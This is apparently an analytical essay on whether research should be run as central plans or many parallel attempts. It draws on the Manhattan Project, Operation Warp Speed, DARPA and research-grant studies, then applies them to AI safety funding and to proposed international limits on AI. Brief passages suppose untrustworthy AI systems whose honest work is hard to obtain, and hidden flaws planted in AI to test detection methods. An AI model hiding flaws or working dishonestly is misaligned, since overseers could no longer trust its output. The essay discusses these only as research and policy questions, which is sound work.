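OSRD started the American research on atomic weapons and handed it to the Army in 1943. Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that the scientists could at first estimate how much material a bomb needed only to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 pounds.

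The chemist James Conant, who helped direct the work, argued in 1942 that five methods of making this material looked equally promising and that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse". The project then built plants to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium in two ways, and reactors to make plutonium. It also worked on two main bomb designs. The "gun" fired one piece of material at another, and the backup, implosion, used explosives to crush a plutonium core.

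By mid-1944, neither of the project's uranium plants was enriching its product enough. Plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would fizzle. The gun, which was the leading design, could still use uranium, but the project couldn't make enough enriched uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory, reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks.

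The managers solved the uranium problem by combining methods that had been competing, feeding slightly enriched uranium from one plant into the next. For the first stage they used thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected at the outset. It was available in 1944 because the physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it separately for the Navy.

In Nelson's example of the fighter aircraft, the Air Force finishes one design and drops the rest. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, benefited partly from combining several partial successes, which is a further reason to fund more than one approach. The project also benefited from work outside the plan, so even a funder with a short deadline and a large budget may gain by leaving some teams undirected.

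But this is one case, and economists made it their standard example of parallel research because it worked. The project's leaders also justified its cost by the need to build a bomb before Germany, which never came close to having one and surrendered two months before the first American test.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. The program included six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the government's auditors at GAO. Companies began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and the government bore much of the financial risk.

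Regulators authorised two of the vaccines in December 2020, after trials in which each was about 95% effective. Both used messenger RNA, a technology that had never produced an approved vaccine. The two protein-based candidates used a much older technology but took longer, and one never received US authorisation. A funder that had backed only the most established technology would have waited longer for a vaccine.

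Production fell well short of the plan. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. The programme's scientific head had predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, which BioCentury called too optimistic by an order of magnitude.

Economists had urged governments to spend much more. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) models which vaccines a government should back. In the model, vaccines that use the same technology can fail together, so a second candidate of the same kind adds less protection than one of a different kind. The paper concludes that buyers should pay for factories directly and accept most of the risk of failure. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) explains that companies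 would otherwise build too little capacity, because their profits don't reflect everything society gains from an earlier vaccine.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, one of the group, writes in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that it advised rich countries to invest $100 billion or more in total. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), he puts actual spending at perhaps $20 billion. He values the capacity available in 2021, enough to vaccinate 3 billion people, at $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 per person. Going from 2 billion to 3 billion was worth $2.4 trillion, or $2,400 per extra person. Even if the model overstated that benefit tenfold, the true value would be $240 per person, several times what governments paid for the vaccine. The case for spending more therefore doesn't depend on the model's exact numbers.

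The programme's own contribution is harder to judge. Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, accepted a large advance order but no American money for development, and might have succeeded without the programme. Still, the programme is good evidence for funding a planned portfolio of attempts when each is expensive, time is short, and a trial can establish which ones worked.

### Programme managers with discretion

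DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, gives individual managers a budget for a few years and lets them choose and stop projects. ARPA-E does the same for energy technology. A manager can build a portfolio around one goal without asking a committee to approve every change.

DARPA is famous for early work on the internet, but its overall success rate is unknown. Federal auditors who reviewed it in 2015 couldn't reliably tell how many of 150 recently completed programmes had led to technology that anyone used, because DARPA had defined and recorded its results inconsistently.

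Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney examined ARPA-E's internal records and found that managers often passed over proposals with higher average scores. The managers tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A committee that ranks proposals by average score would reject many of these, so a manager's discretion can make a portfolio more varied.

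ARPA-E's results are mixed. A 2017 review by the National Academies found that about half of its projects had produced journal articles, 13% had produced patents and a quarter had attracted further funding. Goldstein and other colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. These companies produced more patents than rejected applicants and other clean-technology start-ups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other start-ups. The sample is small, and the rejected applicants may have been weaker from the start. The findings suggest that managers with discretion can find inventive projects, but don't establish that such projects are more likely to succeed commercially.

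### Team size and grant size

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams tend to disrupt a field with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. Their measure of disruption is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the sources. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its own sources less necessary.

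If a is 12 and b and c are both 4, the paper's score is 8/20, or 0.4. If later authors wrote longer reference lists, so that half of the 12 also cited one of the paper's sources, the score would fall to (6 − 10)/20, or −0.2, even though the paper would be no less original.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised this problem with the index. After adjusting for longer reference lists and other changes, they found that the relation between team size and disruption was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more. The original result is therefore weak evidence for preferring small teams. Team size also differs from central direction, since a central body can fund many small teams, as OSRD did for malaria.

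Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie (2013) looked at grant size among Canadian researchers in three fields. Researchers with larger grants had more impact, measured by publications and citations, but the relation was weak and impact rose less than in proportion to funding. If impact rose with the square root of funding, for example, four grants of $100,000 would have twice the impact of one grant of $400,000. Researchers who held a second grant from another federal council did no better than those who didn't.

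Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared NIH applicants just above and just below the cut-off for funding. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. Many rejected applicants probably found money elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence about fields where rejected applicants have no other source of funding.

These studies support spreading money widely when a single team can afford a serious attempt. They cover ordinary grants to researchers who already had laboratories, so they provide almost no evidence on whether one $50 million experiment is better than fifty small ones.

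### Scores and lotteries

Most public funders choose projects by asking other researchers to score them. NIH relies heavily on this system and spends about $30 billion a year (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, *NIH Peer Review*). Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested the scores on more than 130,000 NIH grants. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers.

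Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed these data using only the grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20%, and found that the scores hardly predicted productivity. In an experiment by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), 43 reviewers scored 25 applications that NIH had eventually funded. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more similar than their scores for different applications. Reviewers can apparently reject weak proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones. These studies don't show what rejected applicants would have done with the money.

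Reviewers may also share a bias against unusual work. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to 142 reviewers and found that the more novel proposals got lower scores. A field with only one funder, or several that use the same reviewers, may therefore neglect good but unusual ideas. This supports having independent funders, or managers who can overrule a low average score.

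Some funders now choose by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done so for exploratory grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries to break ties. In a 2020 survey of the New Zealand applicants, 63% supported the lottery for exploratory grants and 40% for other kinds. The British Academy began a trial with small grants in 2022 and reported a wider range of applicants and winners. The Academy compared the results with those from earlier years, so other changes might explain part of the difference.

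As of 2026, no trial appears to have established whether lotteries lead to better or worse research than selection by reviewers. A lottery among equally rated proposals allows a fair comparison of winners and losers, but this measures the value of getting a grant, not of choosing by lottery. To compare the two methods, a funder would have to assign proposals to them at random and follow the results for years. The evidence supports using a lottery to avoid arguments over tiny differences in score, but it gives no reason to drop the quality check.

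### The programmes people forget

Famous programmes make large plans seem to work more often than they do, because of survivorship bias. Suppose governments run 100 large programmes and 20 succeed. If people remember all 20 successes but only 10 of the failures, two thirds of the programmes they remember will have succeeded. A fairer test would follow every programme that a funder started, which the auditors could not do for DARPA.

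Several well-funded plans disappointed their sponsors, including the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's government began in 1982. It spent about $400 million over ten years on computers that would reason by logic. The project built working machines that ran many logical steps in parallel. But ordinary computers had become fast and cheap by then, and logic programming did not lead to machines with human-like reasoning. Most of the work rested on the assumption that it would, and meeting the technical targets could not make that assumption true.

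DARPA responded to the Japanese project with the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The programme funded a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, a system for managing naval battles and advances in hardware, but it never produced the general machine intelligence that was its goal.

The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Its founder had promised to simulate a human brain within a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 that the plan was too narrow, and the project changed its management and broadened its aims. It produced brain atlases and computing tools, but not the promised simulation.

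Scattered research can also achieve little. Gross and Sampat describe American work on malaria drugs in the 1930s as disorganised and poorly funded. American troops eventually used atabrine, a drug that a German company had developed before the war.

The search for COVID-19 treatments is a clearer example. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock (2021), officials at the US drug regulator, examined 2,895 arms of clinical trials, each a group of patients given one treatment. Only about 5% belonged to trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Britain's RECOVERY trial instead tested several treatments under one plan in many hospitals. Within about three months it found that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The small trials had divided up patients who could have provided a clear answer in a larger trial. This is the strongest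 evidence here for central coordination, and it comes from a case where a useful experiment was too large for a single team.

These failures were chosen because they are instructive, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them either. The record of scattered efforts also has survivorship bias, since people remember the lone inventor who succeeded and forget the others who tried.

### When nobody can test the result

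Funders can learn from a vaccine trial or a bomb test which approach worked. Many goals in AI safety lack such a test, because researchers can't safely create the most dangerous situations to see whether a method works in them. Funders can still support several approaches, but they may not recognise the one that succeeded.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Each approach has an independent 10% chance of working. The funder tests them all and adopts one at random from those that pass. An imperfect test fails working approaches and passes useless ones at the same rate. Without a test, the funder just picks one.

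| Quality of the test | Chance of adopting a working approach, out of 10 | Out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 65% | 88% |
| Wrong 5% of the time | 53% | 65% |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 29% | 31% |
| No test | 10% | 10% |

With ten approaches and a test that is wrong 20% of the time, doubling the number of approaches raises the chance that the funder adopts one that works by only two percentage points. Cutting the test's error rate to 5% raises it by 24 points. The poor test also creates false confidence, because the funder has a 66% chance of adopting one of the ten that passed but doesn't work. In a field like this, a funder may gain more by paying for better tests than by adding projects.

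Warp Speed's success is therefore a poor guide to AI safety as a whole, but a better guide to parts of it, such as the search for hidden flaws in AI systems, where researchers can plant a flaw and check which methods find it. A central body could run a planned portfolio of such methods and pay for shared experiments that no single team can afford. It would still have to ask whether planted flaws resemble the ones that matter. Otherwise it might meet its targets without achieving its purpose, as the Fifth Generation project did.

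OSRD's contracts are easier to copy because a funder can state a problem in general terms and renew the contract at short intervals, even if the final goal is vague. The funder then has to judge progress by opinion, and the evidence on peer review suggests it should expect good judges to disagree. Giving several managers separate budgets would keep one person's mistake from ending every unusual project.

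Funders can give long grants to able people without setting a precise goal at the start, but the main evidence that such grants work comes from citations. If most researchers in a field share a false assumption, they may cite work that depends on it and ignore work that challenges it. Five-year grants are also slow. If AI automates AI research in 2027 or 2028, a scientist who starts exploring now may have little to show before then, and the funder won't have reached the first renewal decision.

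## How is AI safety work divided between plans and independent projects?

AI companies run their own safety teams, a few philanthropists pay for much of the safety work outside them, and governments run some programmes. No equivalent of the wartime research office assigns problems to all these groups, although one funder gives so much that its decisions affect most of the field outside the companies.

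### Who pays for the work

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Mostly research by its own staff, plus some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No way to apply for safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Its own research and occasional calls |
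| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m | Takes no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Open applications, which recommenders rate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Open applications, with a similar method |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | No open application |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | Four of the five take open applications |

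Many of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving's billion also covers other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics. If the figures are taken at face value, Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The total for 2025 is about $570 million. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, put the effective altruism movement's 2019 spending on AI safety at about $40 million.

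The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. They rarely publish the amount, so outsiders can't reliably say what share of the work the companies do. That share is probably large, because their staff can study the most advanced systems before anyone else. Companies also support outside research. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

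### How funders choose

Coefficient Giving relies on programme officers, who specialise in an area and look for grants in it. According to Manifund, 43 of Coefficient Giving's 119 grantmaking staff work on AI teams. The 232 grants listed for 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. The funder also invites proposals on particular subjects, and in September 2026 it began recruiting founders for organisations it thinks the field lacks, with funding from $200,000 to over $200 million. Recruiting founders is closer to a plan, because the funder identifies a gap and then finds someone to fill it.

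The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, using a method called the S-Process. Several recommenders each estimate how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do, how many dollars the applicant could use, and how quickly the value of each additional dollar falls. The donor rates the recommenders in a similar way. A program then allocates the money in small steps, such as $1,000 at a time.

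In an example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben rate a research lab and a campaign group, and the value of a dollar falls in a straight line to zero.

| | Lab: value of first dollar | Lab: most it can use | Campaign: value of first dollar | Campaign: most it can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | $400,000 | 2 | $400,000 |
| Ben | 4 | $400,000 | 8 | $200,000 |

The donor trusts Anna and Ben equally, so the two recommenders take turns allocating $1,000 until they have given away $400,000. On each turn, the recommender chooses the applicant for which they value another $1,000 more, given what it has already received from both of them. Anna gives all her money to the lab. Ben gives only to the campaign until each applicant has about $133,000. At that point, another dollar is worth 2.7 to him in either place, so he starts to divide his money between them. The lab ends up with $240,000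 and the campaign with $160,000.

The result would have been the same even if Anna had thought the campaign harmful, unless she had talked Ben out of it. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms that the method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In that round, one group of three recommenders gave $326,000 to an AI governance lab at Brown University. The other two groups gave it nothing, as did a simulated recommender that averaged everybody's ratings.

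The method therefore protects unusual ideas, which ordinary peer review rejects by averaging reviewers' opinions. It also rewards applicants for asking for more money. If the campaign had persuaded Ben that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, it would have received $200,000 instead of $160,000. The method also offers little protection against the unilateralist's curse. After disputes in 2026, the organisation that runs the process set up a panel of nine outside groups to comment on grants that might do harm, but their opinions aren't binding.

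Regranting goes further in the same direction by letting one person spend a donor's budget without asking a committee. On Manifund's own platform, where donors and regrantors fund public proposals, about 167 projects received $7 million in the first ten months of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of $400,000–500,000 each for quick grants between its main rounds.

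The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is more like a planned portfolio. The institute published a list of research problems and invited proposals from several disciplines, including computer science and economics. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders are among the backers that have contributed over £27 million to the project, so the companies are helping to pay for research they don't direct.

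### A programme with one thesis

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors much the same freedom that DARPA gives its managers. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the thesis that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks mathematical guarantees of safety. Some teams would build tools for writing and checking the proofs, and another would train specialised AI to use those tools.

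In 2025 the director, David Dalrymple, cancelled the training part shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI system of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected general-purpose AI to soon have many of the skills he had planned to pay for, and thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. The decision took two conversations after a colleague asked why they didn't stop.

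The programme moved the £18 million to the tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, its new director, Ammann, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The programme changed course faster than most committees would have, but it had to change because two of its founding assumptions had failed, one about the pace of AI and the other about politics. The tools survived because they are useful whether or not anyone adopts gatekeepers.

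### The case for exploring

People who favour many independent attempts argue that nobody can write the plan, because there is no agreed theory of what would make advanced AI safe. Some of them prefer a "playbook", a set of measures that each help a little if they partly succeed, and would put more money into whichever ones work. They can also point to surprises like Dalrymple's, since a plan written in 2024 would have set aside money for skills that AI soon acquired anyway.

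Their other complaint is that too few funders make independent decisions. The six funders in Manifund's list that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Even separate funds share donors and judges. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz also gave $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. He and Tallinn both give to Lightcone Commons, and two of its evaluators, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, were recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. Funders also often support the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of one research organisation, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

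Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he describes wanting a system that requires less trust and lets donors give without building their own foundation. Lightcone Commons may bring in new donors, but so far it has mostly given existing donors another way to choose what to fund.

Small grants have become easier to get. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, and takes an average of five days to decide on its quickest ones. A team that needs several million dollars for an unpopular idea has fewer options. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants averaged about $550,000, and most of the smaller open funders rarely give more than that. If Coefficient Giving's staff reject such a team, it may have no other source of funding.

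### Research or advocacy?

Some critics say that grantmakers favour research because they are researchers themselves. One critic, who ran an advocacy group that depended on donors in the field, counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the grantmaking teams. The critic argues that good policy ideas already exist but lack people to turn them into bills and campaign for them. The critic also found that the big funders use no written scoring criteria for most governance grants, so nobody can check whether a decision reflects the funder's goals or its staff's tastes.

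The right ratio depends on what the next dollar would achieve in each kind of work, which a headcount doesn't measure. Part of the imbalance may be due to American tax law, which penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying. Advocacy can also backfire, and the organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

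Some funders do support advocacy. The largest recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round was $1.6 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI legislation. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI.

The criticism about written criteria is harder to answer. Scores could push applicants towards whatever is easy to count, such as meetings with officials, and the studies of peer review suggest that scores wouldn't rank good projects reliably. But the critic would let funders overrule a score if they wrote down why. That would take little effort, and funders could later compare their reasons with what happened.

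### What is known about results

Most published results are counts of activity. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, reports 30 launches and 200 career changes. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, has reported that about 80% of its earlier alumni work on AI safety. Programmes like this select people who are already keen to enter the field, so some would have entered it anyway. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help show how many.

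Evaluations of individual grants are rarer. In 2021 Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that about half had gone at least as well as expected and about a quarter had gone worse, and he had too little information to judge the rest. The sample was small, and only one person assessed it. The fund closed in August 2026, and its last narrative report covered grants up to March 2024. Gavin Leech and colleagues regularly survey dozens of technical research agendas. Their survey helps funders spot crowded and empty areas, but doesn't measure which agendas reduce risk.

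None of these results compares programme officers, the S-Process and regrantors with one another, so a funder can't use them to decide which picks better work. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and other funders, so different judges already see some of the same proposals. If the funders recorded every rating and followed all the applicants, including the rejected ones, they could see whose ratings best predicted the quality of later work. They would still need an agreed measure of quality, which the field lacks.

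### When AI does the trying

AI agents are greatly reducing the human work that some kinds of attempt require. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The Safeguarded AI programme is designing tools that would let many agents explore different proofs at once and record the attempts that fail.

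How much this helps depends on how well someone can check the results. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of working, and a funder adopts one at random from those that pass a check. Suppose also that the check is imperfect, passing 1% of the failures and rejecting 1% of the successes.

| Attempts | Chance of adopting one that works, perfect check | Same, with a check that is wrong 1% of the time |
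|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 39% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 33% |

With the imperfect check, the chance never rises above 33%, however many attempts the agents make, because failures are so common that most of the attempts that pass the check are failures.

Formal proofs can be checked almost perfectly by a small, trusted program. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem describes what people want, and Ammann expects human effort to concentrate there. Most safety research has no such checker. In METR's experiments, AI systems designed no useful tests of AI, and their gains on NanoGPT soon levelled off. A thousand copies of one AI are also likely to share its blind spots, so their attempts are less independent than those of a thousand people. Cheap AI agents therefore increase the value of better checks and of funding people who would try something the AI wouldn't.

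### The case for a plan

The two most detailed plans published recently are mainly about controlling the development of AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, proposed a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

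| | Plan A | Proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect | Lead a coalition that does much the same, and ban clusters larger than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000) outside monitored sites |
| AI companies | Keep training AI below a shared limit on ability, which rises over time, and publish their methods | Train nothing with more than 10²⁴ operations, and get approval above 10²² |
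| Researchers | Use AI as able as the best humans to solve the safety problem | Stop research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Other countries | Follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth | Join, or face export controls, sanctions and possibly stronger action |
| Duration | Until about 2040, or longer if needed | Until development is safe, possibly decades |

Both groups think scattered safety work can't succeed while companies and countries are racing. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which developers who fear a catastrophe carry on because they expect someone else to build superintelligence if they don't. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up if China stopped too.

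The treaty's limit would forbid training a new system on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms would undermine any limit on computing power. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about four years, and training it would no longer require approval.

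Plan A's makers let AI improve under the plan because they don't expect a deal to last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their example of the START nuclear treaties, which collapsed after thirty years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives another reason. The AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. So the plan has the two countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, once AI is as able as the best humans, keep that AI in guarded data centres, and use it for safety research until about 2040.

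Scher and colleagues call relying on automated safety research an irresponsible gamble. They argue that the first AI systems able to do such research might not be good enough to solve the safety problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous. People would also need either trustworthy systems or a way to get honest work out of untrustworthy ones. Scher and colleagues are mainly criticizing plans for a short pause, whereas Plan A allows about a decade and much tighter security. But Plan A still depends on people telling good safety research from bad, so it has the same problem of an imperfect check.

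The AI Futures Project accepts that a full stop would be better if the deal were stable and if more capable AI did little to help with safety. So the two groups disagree mostly about whether the deal would be politically stable and how useful more capable AI would be for safety research. There is little evidence on either question.

### What can run in parallel

Plan A would centralise the limits on AI but leave much of the research spread across several companies in several countries. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors hopes that many people with years of access to human-level AI will make progress. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that outsiders can check their work. This openness would expose dangerous methods, but it might also lead the companies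 to copy one another, so a funder would still have reason to pay for unfashionable approaches.

Research can be split among independent teams because one team's failure doesn't stop the others from succeeding. A limit on AI development is different, because one large developer who ignores it can undo what the rest have achieved. If ten countries each try a different limit, an eleventh with no limit can still undermine them all. Both proposals are therefore top-down where they need everyone to comply, and both acknowledge that the political will is missing. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

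Independent teams can do much of the preparation for Plan A. The plan needs equipment that lets each country monitor the other's data centres, which Plan A estimates would take one or two years to develop. Several groups could try different designs, and engineers could test them by attempting to cheat. Funders could also pay rival groups to draft treaty terms or campaign for them. None of this work requires a government to agree first, but the plan's limits would take effect only after the governments of the main AI powers had signed the treaty and the companies had complied.
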